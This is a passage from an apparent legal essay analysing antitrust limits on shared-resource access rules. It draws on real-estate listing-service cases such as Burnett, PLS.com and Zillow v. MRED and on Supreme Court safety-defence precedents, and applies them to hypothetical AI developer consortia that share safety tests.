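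The brokerage companies replied that the rule made cooperation possible. One chief executive testified that the offer of payment was "a chief rationale for the existence of" the MLS. A broker who spends weeks showing homes wants to know that they will be paid. According to its trial updates (NAR, 2023), NAR also told the jury that offers would continue without the rule because they were good for buyers and sellers. That argument helped explain why so many sellers made offers, but it also suggested that NAR did not need to require them to do so.

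Judge Stephen Bough decided before trial that the jury would hear the case under the per se rule. The law firm Lathrop GPM's *Missouri Federal Court Denies Summary Judgment to Franchisors on Antitrust Claims* explains that he found enough evidence that the defendants had used NAR's rule to inflate or stabilise commissions, which made the claim one of price fixing among competitors. He also found direct evidence of an agreement in the companies' requirement that their franchisees follow NAR's rule, though a jury could still find that each company had acted independently.

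The choice of legal standard meant that NAR could not defend the rule by showing that guaranteed payment made the listing service better. After the trial, NAR complained that the judge's instructions had wrongly limited how far jurors could consider its evidence of benefits, according to *NAR Challenges Sitzer/Burnett Verdict in Post-Trial Motions* from HGAR, a New York Realtor association.

Reasonable arguments support either choice. The rule concerned payment, which the Realcomp policies did not directly regulate, and it bound competing brokers across the country. But it left the amount open and belonged to a joint venture with real benefits, and the Fifth Circuit had refused to condemn an MLS's membership rules per se for the latter reason. In its 2025 filing, the Justice Department argued that association rules are not automatically exempt from the per se rule, because an agreement that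 is price fixing remains so when it is put in a rulebook. The department did not say how the judge in that case should rule.

### The verdict and the settlement

In October 2023 the jury found against NAR and the companies still in the case and awarded $1.785 billion in damages. Such damages are usually tripled, which would bring the total to about $5.4 billion. The defendants asked the judge to overturn the verdict, but NAR settled in early 2024, before he ruled.

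The Eighth Circuit's *Burnett v. National Association of Realtors*, decided on 19 August 2026, sets out the settlement terms. NAR agreed to pay $418 million and the brokerage group HomeServices $250 million. With the other companies' payments, the total exceeded $1 billion, a third of which went to the sellers' lawyers. The settlement covered people across the country who had sold homes through an MLS over roughly the previous ten years.

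NAR also gave up the rule. Since August 2024, its affiliated listing services have not carried offers of payment to buyers' brokers. Sellers may still make such offers elsewhere, but their broker must first disclose the payment and get their approval. Brokers must tell clients that commissions are negotiable, and may not steer buyers towards homes on which the broker would earn more.

Another term added a new conduct condition, which requires a broker to sign a written agreement with a buyer before touring a home with them. The agreement must state the broker's fee, and the broker cannot receive more than that amount. This lets a buyer see the price and compare it with others. But the Justice Department warned the trial court that the requirement might harm buyers and limit how brokers compete for them, since a buyer must commit to terms before seeing any homes. A rule negotiated as a remedy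 can therefore raise some of the same concerns as the rule it replaces.

Several home sellers and brokers appealed against the settlement. The Eighth Circuit rejected all their arguments and held that the trial judge had acted within his discretion in approving it. The court did not review the jury's verdict or the decision to use the per se rule, so neither has been tested on appeal. Mealey's *8th Circuit Rejects More Arguments To Undo Housing Commission Settlements* (2026) reports that in September the same court rejected four more appeals, against related settlements worth over $110 million. Ohio REALTORS's *Court Affirms the Sitzer-Burnett Settlement* (2026) says the new practices remain in force.

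Commissions had not fallen sharply by the following spring. The Justice Department cites a Federal Reserve analysis from May 2025 that put the average payment to a buyer's broker at 2.7 percent and found that the old six percent norm persisted to some extent. This is a reason for caution about how much of the price was due to the rule, and about the jury's damages. It does not show that the rule was harmless, because habits may take years to change and many sellers still offer to pay the buyer's broker.

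### Where the line falls

A useful first test is whether the condition is an ancillary restraint, meaning one that the shared resource needs, such as a duty to enter accurate details. Realcomp's database did not need to keep discount listings off public websites. NAR had told Realcomp in 2006 that including them would not detract from the purpose of an MLS.

The compensation rule is a harder case because payment did encourage brokers to cooperate. In *Realcomp*, Kovacic relied on guaranteed payment as one reason cooperating brokers had nothing to fear from exclusive agency sellers. Realcomp required every listing to include an offer of compensation, and the FTC did not challenge that requirement. Fourteen years later, a jury held NAR liable for a similar rule. A consortium should not assume that a rule is safe because an agency examined its other rules and did not challenge that one.

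Since 2024, listing services have operated without the rule that required listing brokers to offer compensation to buyers' brokers, and buyers' brokers still get paid. This evidence, which the FTC did not have in 2009, makes it difficult to argue that the database depends on the rule. It does not prove that the rule was price fixing, since a rule can be unnecessary without raising prices.

A condition is not unlawful just because some members find it harder to meet than others. Suppose the Alder service requires brokers to report a price change within a day. Dunn, whose sellers handle most things themselves, may find this harder than the other nine brokers. The rule is still easy to defend, because out-of-date prices waste everyone's time. If Dunn's listings contain more errors, the service can fine Dunn for each one, as it would any other member. Hiding every flat-fee listing would also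 hide Dunn's accurate listings, and would leave the other brokers' errors in place.

AI developers could face the same choice over a shared directory of safety test results. They could require every member to run the tests the same way, because the results would otherwise be impossible to compare. A default search that left out models customers can download and run themselves would be much harder to justify if those models had passed the same tests. Customers could still find them by changing a setting, but that was also true at Realcomp. An agreement on what members charge for a tested model would be even riskier, because a court might refuse to hear any defence of it.

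The developers should also record their reasons when they adopt a rule. If a directory leaves out some models because the tests do not work on them, the minutes should describe the problem and the evidence for it. Realcomp's governors had no such record to show the FTC.

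## Rules on what members do outside the shared resource

Realcomp's policies controlled how it displayed listings that members had already entered in its database. Some access rules go further and govern where a broker advertises a home, or which homes a website leaves out. Since 2022, courts have considered a nationwide rule that brokers had to follow, a rule that local listing services could ignore, and a rule that a Chicago service enforced by cutting off Zillow's listings for two days.

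### The Clear Cooperation Policy

Since 2020 NAR has required its affiliated listing services to apply the Clear Cooperation Policy, under which brokers must enter a home in the local MLS within one business day of marketing it publicly. Public marketing includes yard signs, websites, and networks through which several brokerages share listings. A seller who wants privacy can choose an "office exclusive", which the broker may promote only within its own firm, one person at a time.

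The stated aim is wide exposure, and brokers might need a rule to achieve it. Suppose the largest broker in the Alder example, Hale, has 150 of the 500 homes and stops putting them in the database. Hale's clients can still see all 500 homes, while other brokers' clients can see only 350. Buyers then have a reason to hire Hale, and the other brokers have a reason to hide their own listings. If they all do, the database will mainly hold homes that nobody wanted to buy privately.

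Sellers may lose money too. Zillow's *Complaint* (2026) against the Chicago service cites several studies of homes sold outside an MLS. A California listing service looked at about 25,000 listings and found that homes first marketed privately sold for $27,000 less on average. Zillow's own researchers put the typical loss at $4,975, and a San Francisco Realtor association reported a gap of about $302,000. All three organisations benefit when sellers list widely. The estimates also vary so much that some probably reflect differences between the homes, not just how brokers marketed them.

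Brokers have their own reason to keep a listing private, since they may get to represent both the buyer and the seller and earn both commissions. Zillow, citing Compass's internal data, says Compass represented both sides in 31 percent of its sales outside an MLS and 18 percent of its other sales.

The main objection to Clear Cooperation is that it prevents rival listing networks from having exclusive listings. Suppose a few small Alder brokers start a private network to compete with the MLS. Any home they share through it must appear in the MLS by the next business day, so the new network cannot keep any listing exclusive. The exception for office exclusives does not help them, because it covers only homes that a broker keeps within one firm. That exception helps Hale, which can show a private listing to a third of the town's agents within its own firm, far more than it helps a broker with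 two agents.

### The PLS.com suit

PLS.com ran a network of this kind, where brokers from different firms showed each other homes that the sellers did not want to advertise to the public. It sued NAR and three large listing services, including Midwest Real Estate Data (MRED), the Chicago service that Zillow later sued.

PLS.com alleged a group boycott. Under Clear Cooperation, brokers could put listings on PLS.com's network only if they also gave them to the MLS, its much larger competitor. A broker who already paid for the MLS had little reason to pay for PLS.com too. PLS.com argued that the condition removed its network's only selling point, which was listings that were not on the MLS.

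The trial judge dismissed the suit because PLS.com had not shown how the policy harmed people who buy and sell homes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reinstated the suit in *PLS.com v. National Association of Realtors* (2022). The court reasoned that brokers are themselves customers of listing networks, so if the policy left them with fewer networks, and therefore higher fees or worse service, it harmed competition even if no home buyer paid more. The court also held that PLS.com had alleged enough to support its claim of an illegal boycott.

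The Ninth Circuit's decision establishes that an industry body cannot get such a claim dismissed at the outset by arguing that consumers further down the chain were unharmed. Because a court reviewing a complaint assumes that the facts in it are true, the Ninth Circuit did not weigh the benefits of wide exposure or hold Clear Cooperation unlawful. If AI developers had to give all their incident data to one shared database, a competing database could argue that the developers themselves were the customers who lost a choice.

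### REX and an optional rule

Three years later the same court ruled against REX, a discount brokerage that kept its homes out of listing services. Its sellers therefore did not have to offer buyers' brokers the commission that the rule in *Burnett* would have required. REX relied on Zillow and similar sites to reach buyers. In 2021 Zillow began taking listings directly from MLSs and put homes from other sources under a separate tab that users had to click to see. NAR had a rule against mixing MLS listings with others but let each local service decide whether to adopt it.

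REX sued Zillow and NAR and lost its antitrust claims before trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result on 3 March 2025, and REX petitioned the Supreme Court in September (Supreme Court docket, *Real Estate Exchange, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc*, 2025). Local services could decline the rule, so its existence did not prove that NAR and Zillow had agreed to hide REX's homes.

The harm to REX resembled the harm to Realcomp's discount brokers, whose listings members could also find if they changed a setting. But Realcomp had plainly adopted its own policies, while REX had to connect Zillow's web design to a NAR rule that others could choose whether to adopt. The two Ninth Circuit cases also reached the court at different stages. PLS.com needed only a plausible complaint, whereas REX had already had the chance to gather evidence. The outcomes therefore don't establish that mandatory rules are illegal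 and optional ones are safe.

It also matters who can opt out of a rule. A local MLS could decline NAR's rule against mixing listings, but once it adopted the rule, websites using its data had to comply. Under the reasoning of *American Needle*, a plaintiff could challenge that local decision as an agreement among the brokers who control the MLS. Calling a rule a recommendation is unlikely to help an AI consortium that expels members for ignoring it.

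### More freedom for local services

In March 2025 NAR relaxed its rules. A seller may now tell a broker to enter a home in the MLS but keep it off other brokers' websites and public search sites for a time. Local services set the details. Suppose the Alder service allows a delay of 30 days. All ten brokers would still see the home in the database and could tell their clients about it, but it would not appear on Zillow for those 30 days.

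Zillow alleges that NAR gave in to pressure from Compass and other brokerages, which had opposed Clear Cooperation for years. The change did little for a business like PLS.com, since homes must still be entered in the MLS. It mostly helped sellers and brokers who wanted to keep homes off the public sites for a while. The largest of those sites responded within weeks.

### Zillow's ban and MRED's rule

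Zillow announced its Listing Access Standards in April 2025. If a broker first markets a home to a select group, for example behind a registration wall or only to people who agree to work with that brokerage, Zillow will not show the home for as long as the same agent or brokerage has the listing. Zillow warns agents twice before it starts excluding their listings. A seller can still keep a home truly private by giving written instructions and signing a waiver that explains the drawbacks. Zillow adopted this policy alone, which helped its defense when Compass sued over the policy in New York.

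Chicago was more difficult because MRED had its own private network, which Zillow says it has run since 2016. Only brokers who subscribe to MRED can see the homes on it (Lounsberry 2026, *Disgusted*). From at least 2018, MRED required brokers to enter every listing in either the private network or the main database, within 48 hours of taking it on or 24 hours of advertising it. A Chicago seller could therefore hide a home from the public but not from competing brokers. The rule removes much of the advantage that Hale had in Alder without forcing any seller to advertise.

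MRED supplies its listings to websites through a data feed. Its rules originally let a website filter the feed by objective criteria, including the type of listing, so a site could show only lakefront houses. In October 2025 MRED added a rule that a website may not exclude homes based directly or indirectly on who the broker or brokerage is. An MRED employee told Zillow that a policy suppressing listings from certain brokerages would break the new rule.

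Zillow's policy depended on how a broker had marketed a home, and it applied to every brokerage. MRED could still reasonably argue that the policy depended on which brokerage listed the home, because a home that Zillow had excluded could appear again if the seller switched brokerages, even though nothing about the home had changed.

Zillow did not enforce its policy in Chicago because it could not risk losing MRED's listings. It tried to get listings directly from brokerages in case MRED cut it off. Compass ended its direct feeds to Zillow in Chicago in February 2026 and nationwide in May. Zillow says this removed more than a quarter of current Chicago listings from its backup supply.

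On 24 April 2026 MRED and Compass announced an alliance. Compass would put its private listings nationwide into MRED's network and subsidise membership for up to 100,000 of its agents. MRED would protect agents who used the network from bans by websites such as Zillow. In early May MRED asked Zillow why it was not showing six Compass homes in Florida, Georgia and California. MLS Grid, which distributes MRED's data, named the same six and three more, and warned of fines or suspension. Zillow sued MRED and Compass on 12 May.

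### Two days without listings

MRED cut off Zillow's listing feed on Wednesday 20 May. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Zillow Listings Disappear After Local Group Yanks Data* (2026) reports that MRED blocked data on 43,000 properties because Zillow had excluded a handful of homes. Within hours, Zillow had lost more than half of its active Chicago listings, and Compass and Redfin were running advertisements exploiting the gap, according to Online Marketplaces' *Judge Restores Zillow's Chicago Feed But Backs MRED On Banned Listings* (2026).

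Access rules are rarely this easy to enforce. The chance of detecting a violation, p, was close to one, because Compass could look at Zillow's site and report a missing home. V_out was far below V_in, because Zillow had no other source for most of the listings. To comply, Zillow had to give up only the right to exclude a few homes. The same facts would help Zillow show that MRED had market power.

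That Friday, Judge John Tharp ordered MRED to "immediately restore" the feed. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Reclaims Listing Data After Chicago Group Cuts Access* (2026) says the order was to last 14 days, but a version of it stayed in place until September. The order also required Zillow to show nine Compass homes that it had banned. Online Marketplaces reports that Zillow could not apply its ban in ZIP codes where MRED had carried listings, though it could elsewhere. Both sides called the order a win, while *Judge Orders MRED to Restore Listing Feeds, Zillow to Display Banned Properties* (Williams, 2026) described it as a return to the status quo. MRED said it had warned Zillow and that buyers could find the homes on other sites.

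An order of this kind keeps things as they are until a judge can hear evidence. Tharp held a hearing on 1 and 2 July, at which the heads of Compass and MRED testified. Two days before the hearing, MRED asked him to send the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. MRED said that Zillow had agreed to arbitrate disputes about its data feeds (Real Estate News, *MRED makes bid to compel arbitration in battle with Zillow*, 2026). Zillow accused MRED of wanting to move the case "behind closed doors". It also argued that the arbitration clause was in a separate agreement with MLS Grid, which it had never signed as a party (RISMedia, 2026).

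### What the September ruling decided

Tharp ruled for MRED in September. He dissolved the order that protected Zillow's access and sent the dispute over Zillow's listings contract to arbitration. According to Claims Journal, he found too little evidence to support Zillow's claim that MRED and Compass had boycotted it. He accepted that losing the feed would hurt Zillow but said Zillow could avoid the harm by not enforcing its ban.

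| Question | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Must MRED keep supplying Zillow while the dispute continues? | No |
| Had Zillow shown enough evidence of a boycott to keep its court order? | No |
| Who will hear the dispute over the listings contract? | An arbitrator |
| Does Zillow's ban break MRED's rules? | For the arbitrator |
| Did MRED and Compass in fact organise an illegal boycott? | No final decision |
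| Is MRED's filtering rule lawful under antitrust law? | No final decision |

MRED said the decision supported listing services that enforce their rules consistently, and Compass said it "affirms that choice belongs to the homeowner". Both statements go further than the ruling, because refusing a plaintiff temporary protection does not mean approving the conduct it complained about. Zillow said it would continue the case in arbitration. An arbitrator's decision binds the parties but sets no precedent, so the most direct test yet of a rule against filtering may give others little guidance.

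The judge's point about avoidable harm makes sense for a temporary order, which courts reserve for serious harm that damages could not later repair. It would be a poor test of whether a rule is lawful, because a firm can almost always avoid punishment by obeying the rule. Dunn could have avoided expulsion from the Alder service by raising its $500 fee, but that would not justify a rule against low fees.

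### The arguments on each side

Garza (2026), in *MRED and Compass Argue Zillow Not Entitled to Court Order*, quotes MRED and Compass describing the case as "two sets of rules at war with each other". On this view, Zillow had a rule about how brokers may market homes and a very large audience with which to enforce it, and it wanted to keep using the brokers' pooled listings while punishing some of those brokers. A listing service has a legitimate interest in websites treating its members evenly. The FTC had required something similar of Realcomp when it barred Realcomp from hiding listings based on the type of contract behind them.

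Zillow responds that MRED and Compass each run a private network and compete with Zillow for new listings, so their alliance brought competitors together against a rival. Zillow adds that an MLS acting in its own interest would want its listings shown as widely as possible and would not withhold tens of thousands of public listings to protect the few that brokers had marketed privately. Zillow also points to the timing of MRED's rule change. In or around October 2025, the head of Compass wrote to at least eight listing services, urging them to block Zillow's feeds unless Zillow repealed its policy, and MRED changed its rule the same month.

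This evidence is suggestive but has gaps. Zillow believes MRED received the message from Compass but did not claim to know this. Compass affiliates hold three of the 15 seats on MRED's board, but two of the three represent brands Compass finished buying only in January 2026, after the rule had changed. Zillow's account of MRED's motives is also hard to keep consistent, because if MRED has a private network that competes with Zillow, it had its own reason to oppose the ban and did not need an agreement with Compass.

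Zillow might have had an easier case if it had challenged the rule itself. Brokers and Realtor associations own MRED, and its board has the final say on rule changes. Zillow could have relied on *American Needle* to treat the rule as an agreement among those owners, without proving a secret deal between the board and one member. It would still have had to show that the rule harmed competition. Zillow could argue that the rule prevents websites from competing by promising to refuse previously hidden listings. MRED could answer that buyers are better off when every site shows every home.

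Zillow also has a commercial interest in the outcome. In April 2026 it launched Zillow Preview, which advertises homes on Zillow's site before they reach the MLS, and a ban on competitors' early listings makes that product more attractive. Anyone can see the Preview homes, unlike those in Compass's or MRED's networks, but Compass has accused Zillow of using the product to bypass listing services.

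### What makes such a rule easier to defend

A rule on outside conduct is easiest to justify when that conduct can damage the shared resource. Clear Cooperation is fairly easy to justify on this ground, because an MLS consists of the listings its members contribute and loses value if they keep their best ones elsewhere. The same reasoning would support requiring members of an AI incident database to report their own incidents to it, but not requiring them to follow a particular release schedule, since the database would be just as complete whenever they released their models.

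MRED's rule against filtering also has some connection to its database, because brokers may be less willing to pool listings if a website can use the pool to discipline them. But the rule is less necessary than Clear Cooperation. Zillow says most listing services with a similar filtering rule did not object to its policy, and Zillow enforced the policy in other regions without those databases failing.

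A rule should cover no more conduct than its purpose requires. A Chicago listing service has an obvious interest in how websites present Chicago homes. Its interest in Florida homes is harder to see, and in this case it arose from a new alliance with the brokerage that had listed them. The penalty can also be too broad. MRED withheld about 43,000 listings in a dispute over nine, or roughly 4,800 for each disputed listing. It could first have tried a fine, or kept the feed running while an arbitrator decided whether Zillow was in breach.

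MRED's older rule on private listings is a good model of restraint. Clear Cooperation, as NAR first wrote it, usually made sellers choose between marketing a home to everyone and marketing it only within one brokerage. MRED let sellers keep a listing from the public as long as all its members could see it. This addressed brokers' concern about being shut out of each other's listings, but did less for buyers who search on their own. It also didn't help competing networks such as PLS.com, because brokers still had to submit those listings to MRED.

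Making a rule optional helps if members can decline it in practice. A local rule lets other regions try something different, so buyers and sellers can compare the results. That advantage disappears if the same rule is adopted everywhere. Zillow alleges that a California listing service adopted wording very close to MRED's in May 2026, and that Realtracs, which serves the Tennessee area, had already barred websites from dropping any listing without the seller's permission. Both services had announced partnerships with Compass. Each may have decided independently, but a website that faces the same condition in every large market has no more choice than it would under a national mandate.

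A court will also look at who gains from a rule. Clear Cooperation protects the existing MLSs from new networks, and MRED's rule protects its own private network and that of its largest customer. Such benefits do not make a rule illegal, since most useful rules benefit somebody, but they make the other evidence more important, particularly whether buyers and sellers benefit too. A consortium can reduce suspicion of self-interest by asking members who sell a competing product not to vote on the rule. That would have been difficult at MRED, because the service itself owned one of the products its rule protected.

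## Whether safety can count as a justification

Listing services have mostly defended their access rules as necessary to the database. An AI consortium would often want to argue instead that its rule keeps people safe, including people who have never used an AI model. US courts do not accept safety as a reason for reducing competition, though they accept some narrower safety arguments. European Union courts have been more willing to weigh a public aim against lost competition.

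### The argument for a safety defence

Suppose five large AI developers share a test suite. To use it, each developer must delay the release of every new model for 30 days while outside testers check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A defence of this rule has four premises.

1. The rule restrains rivalry, because members would otherwise race to release first.
2. It prevents serious harm.
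3. The law lets a court weigh that harm against the lost competition.
4. No substantially milder rule would do the job.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the third premise. Suppose the delays cost customers $60 million a year, and the tests eliminate a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The rule then prevents an average of $500 million of damage a year, far more than it costs. But a court that may consider only competition cannot count most of that $500 million.

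A consortium should not concede too quickly that it has harmed competition. If customers can easily buy from a dozen developers outside the group, a plaintiff may be unable to show substantial harm, and the consortium would not need a safety defence. The defence matters when the members have enough market power for the delay to hurt customers.

The second premise needs evidence about the particular rule. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that commercial pressure could push AI developers to neglect safety as they race each other. He suggests joint testing, shared incident reports and agreed pauses in development to prevent this. His concern is plausible, but a judge could not tell from it whether a 30-day delay catches dangerous models.

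### Engineers who would not quote a price

The third premise failed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers. Its code of ethics barred members from giving a client any price information before the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. After choosing an engineer, the client could negotiate a fee and turn to someone else if they failed to agree.

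The Society argued that price competition would endanger the public because careful design is expensive and engineers who had to bid low would be tempted to do inferior work. The trial court never examined whether this happened in practice, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. The ban could protect safety in this way only by keeping fees up, so the Society's defence confirmed the harm that the government alleged.

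The justices accepted that cheap work might sometimes be dangerous and that a client could reasonably decide to ignore price. Congress had even told federal agencies to choose engineers in much the way the Society preferred. But the Society had made that decision for every client. The Court called its defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which rests on the assumption that competition improves safety as well as price. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because so many products, including cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, can cause serious harm that the exception would leave little of the statute.

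Felstead's concern about a race would face the same problem if a consortium used it as a defence in court. If the danger is that developers compete too hard, the remedy is less competition, and under *Professional Engineers* only Congress can choose that. A consortium has a better chance if it identifies a specific hazard and a rule that addresses it. The Society could likewise ask the trial court to allow a narrower guideline against deceptively low bids.

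Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought the majority had gone too far. He pointed out that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may reduce the number of doctors and still be important, and he wanted to leave open whether benefits other than competition could ever justify a restriction. He still voted against the Society because its ban was much broader than its reasons supported. It barred a client from consulting several engineers at once, even after the client had given each of them full details of the job.

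### Dentists who withheld x-rays

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) makes it less useful for an AI developer to argue that the engineers' ban concerned price, whereas a testing rule does not. Dental insurers wanted patients' x-rays so they could avoid paying for unnecessarily expensive treatment. A group of fewer than 100 Indiana dentists agreed not to send them. The group included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette, and insurers in those areas could not get the x-rays.

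The dentists argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for judging treatment, so insurers would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court unanimously rejected this on the law, because it repeated the engineers' argument that customers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted. The Court also rejected it on the facts, because the dentists had no evidence that any patient had suffered. An insurer's clerks could not deny a claim on the basis of an x-ray, because a licensed dentist had to review it first. One of the group's founders had also told colleagues in 1974 that "the name of the game is money".

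The lack of evidence would have been enough to decide the case. The Justice Department had said in its reply brief that the Court did not need to decide how antitrust law should treat claims about quality of care. The Court addressed the legal point anyway, but added that the evidence would have fallen short even if concern for patients could sometimes justify such a restraint.

The dentists also claimed to be upholding an Indiana policy against letting insurers' clerks evaluate x-rays. The FTC found no such policy, and the Court said that one would not have justified the dentists' agreement anyway. Competitors cannot justify acting together against a practice just because the practice is illegal, and a state's policy protects their agreement only if the state actively supervises it. An AI consortium that expels members for breaking a safety statute should not assume that the statute protects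 it from an antitrust suit.

In *Alston*, the Supreme Court again relied on *Professional Engineers*, along with a 1990 case in which criminal defence lawyers had refused court appointments until the government paid them more. In the 1990 case, the Court refused to consider whether the boycott served a social good, and in *Alston* it told the NCAA to take any request for an exemption to Congress. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one expert thinks *Professional Engineers* "arguably" prevents courts and agencies from offsetting competitive harm with other benefits. "Arguably" seems cautious, and Blackmun's doubts have never become the majority view, so a consortium with market power should expect the third premise to fail in a US court.

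This strict approach makes sense because judges are poorly placed to decide how much danger justifies how much lost competition, and competitors who stand to profit from the decision are worse placed. The drawback is that if Congress has not acted on a serious danger, a private rule may be the only protection available, yet the court cannot count the lives the rule saves in its favor.

### Safety as part of competition

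Safety can still help a defendant who shows that a rule makes competition work better. The defendant can argue, for example, that safety is a quality buyers value. Some hospitals might buy an AI model only if it has passed a demanding test that no developer could afford to build alone. A shared test would let developers sell those hospitals a tested model, which they could not otherwise get.

The consortium would need evidence of that demand. The NCAA argued in *Alston* that limits on athletes' pay attracted fans by keeping college sport distinct from professional sport. The trial court found that the NCAA had adopted the limits without considering what fans wanted, and had never defined amateurism consistently. AI developers could offer stronger evidence, such as customers' contracts or sales figures for tested and untested models.

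A rule can also help buyers who cannot judge safety. Suppose a thorough test adds $2 to the cost of a $10 product, and buyers would pay $5 more for a product they knew had passed. If any seller can claim to have tested, buyers have no reason to believe the claim. An honest seller then cannot recover the $2 and stops testing. A common test with published results fixes this by giving buyers information, whereas the Indiana dentists withheld information.

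The Supreme Court was fairly receptive to this kind of argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association had restricted how its members advertised discounts and quality. Because patients find such claims hard to check, the Court thought the restrictions might prevent deception, and it required a closer look at their effects. The same reasoning would support an AI consortium's ban on false safety claims, but it offers much less support for keeping a model off the market once buyers know how it performed.

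Finally, a safety condition can be ancillary to a lawful joint product. Developers that pool a dangerous model for research may each refuse to contribute unless the others promise to store it securely. The Fifth Circuit recognised a similar need in *Realty Multi-List* when it let brokers protect themselves from each other's misconduct, but not police the profession in general.

A footnote in *Professional Engineers* also refers to lower-court decisions upholding safety-related limits on how a product is marketed, provided the limits have no anticompetitive effect and are ancillary to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from lawsuits. This offers a consortium limited help. The Court's main example was a single manufacturer that restricted sales of its professional hair products, and a rule with no anticompetitive effect would rarely need a safety justification.

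### Why harm to strangers is a poor fit

In the 30-day example, suppose customers would suffer 5 percent of the damage from an attack. The rule is then worth $25 million a year to them, but the delays cost them $60 million. The other $475 million of benefit goes to people who are not customers. A consortium would therefore struggle to present the rule as something buyers want, even though a court would not do this calculation itself.

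Better information does not solve the problem, because a well-informed customer may still prefer an early release, and one who wants to build a weapon will prefer the model that failed the test. The ancillary argument can justify rules against misusing the test suite, but the danger here comes from the members' own models.

Legal liability could give buyers a reason to pay for the safety of third parties. If a hospital could be sued for harm that its AI model did to others, it would pay more for a safer model, and the consortium could then argue that its rule improved quality for buyers. A consortium might also argue that one terrible accident would turn customers against every developer, as nuclear executives feared after Three Mile Island, so preventing it would protect demand for everyone's products. Courts should want strong evidence for this second argument, because an established firm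 can always claim that a cheap newcomer will damage the industry's reputation.

### Safety standards that competitors captured

Judges also have practical reasons to be wary of competitors who cite safety. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a maker of gas burners said its rivals had used a safety mark to shut it out. The American Gas Association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice without getting the seal. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that competing manufacturers influenced them, and that gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

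The lower courts dismissed the suit because Radiant had not alleged harm to the public at large. The Supreme Court reinstated it, reasoning that nobody would buy a burner they could not get gas for, and that such a boycott is illegal even if it ruins only one small firm. Radiant had not yet proved its allegations. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a court would probably also ask whether the group had market power or controlled something essential before holding the boycott illegal per se. Radiant could easily have shown this if its customers had no other source of gas.

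The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned competitors who took control of a vote on a product standard. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980, almost all conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors, was steel. A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked the association to approve its product, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. There was a scientific basis for concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

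Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, organised the opposition with other steel companies and sales agents. They recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and paid over $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, so the recruits' votes defeated it. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

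A jury found that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but still held the company liable and awarded $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. Allied Tube claimed immunity because antitrust law protects efforts to influence governments, and governments often adopted the code. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because Allied Tube had gone beyond persuading others and had helped make the association's decision. Justice White, joined by Justice O'Connor, would have protected people who take part in writing safety codes for governments to adopt. The majority ruled only on immunity and did not review whether the steel group's conduct broke the law.

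Honest concern about a competitor's product is therefore not enough to protect an AI developer that votes to exclude that product. The Court said that private safety standards can greatly benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with an economic interest from biasing the result. An outside panel applying published tests would help an AI consortium meet those conditions, especially if the panel also tested the founders' models.

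An association with poor safeguards can be liable along with the competitor that exploits them. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Volunteers on one of its committees had arranged for the society to send a letter that made a new boiler safety device look dangerous, and one of them worked for a competitor of the device's maker.

The Court noted in *Allied Tube* that joint efforts to enforce a product standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on the standard alone. An access rule is a form of enforcement, so a consortium that expels developers needs better safeguards than one that only publishes results. A consortium could reduce its antitrust risk by only publishing results and letting each customer or cloud provider decide independently how to respond, but it would give up much of its power to make developers comply.

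### How mild the rule has to be

The fourth premise concerns whether a milder rule would work. The fire association eventually found one for plastic conduit. Its 1984 code allowed the conduit in buildings of less than three storeys, which avoided the worry about tall buildings. Its 1987 code allowed it in all buildings.

Under *Alston*, the milder rule must be substantially less restrictive and do the same job. A judge is unlikely to think that cutting the delay in the 30-day example to 28 days meets the first requirement. But suppose members release ten models a year and a quick screening test shows that only two contain any dangerous information about biology. Holding back just those two would cut the total delay from 300 days to 60. The broader rule is hard to defend if the screening is reliable, but if it misses one dangerous model in four, the consortium can reply that the alternative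 does not do the same job.

Under this test, a consortium could lose because a milder rule was available, even though that rule was less safe. The court judges the alternative by whether it would preserve the competitive benefit that the consortium has proved, such as customers' confidence in tested models. A warning label might preserve that confidence as well as a delay would, even if the delay would save more lives.

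A defendant's own exceptions can be strong evidence against it. The NCAA already let colleges give each athlete up to $5,980 a year in awards for athletic performance, and the trial judge found that this had not reduced fans' interest. She therefore did not let the NCAA set a lower limit on awards for academic achievement. The engineers had allowed competitive bidding for foreign projects until 1968. A consortium that lets its founders release models after 10 days will find it hard to prove that newcomers must wait 30.

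The order against the NCAA nevertheless left it plenty of discretion. It could define which benefits were related to education, and forbid colleges from giving athletes luxury cars to get to class. Individual conferences, the smaller groups in which colleges compete, could keep stricter limits than the NCAA as a whole.

### The European approach

A safety argument can be raised at two points in EU law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, much like Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The EU's Court of Justice treats some rules with a public aim as outside that prohibition, and Article 101(3) exempts certain agreements that would otherwise be prohibited.

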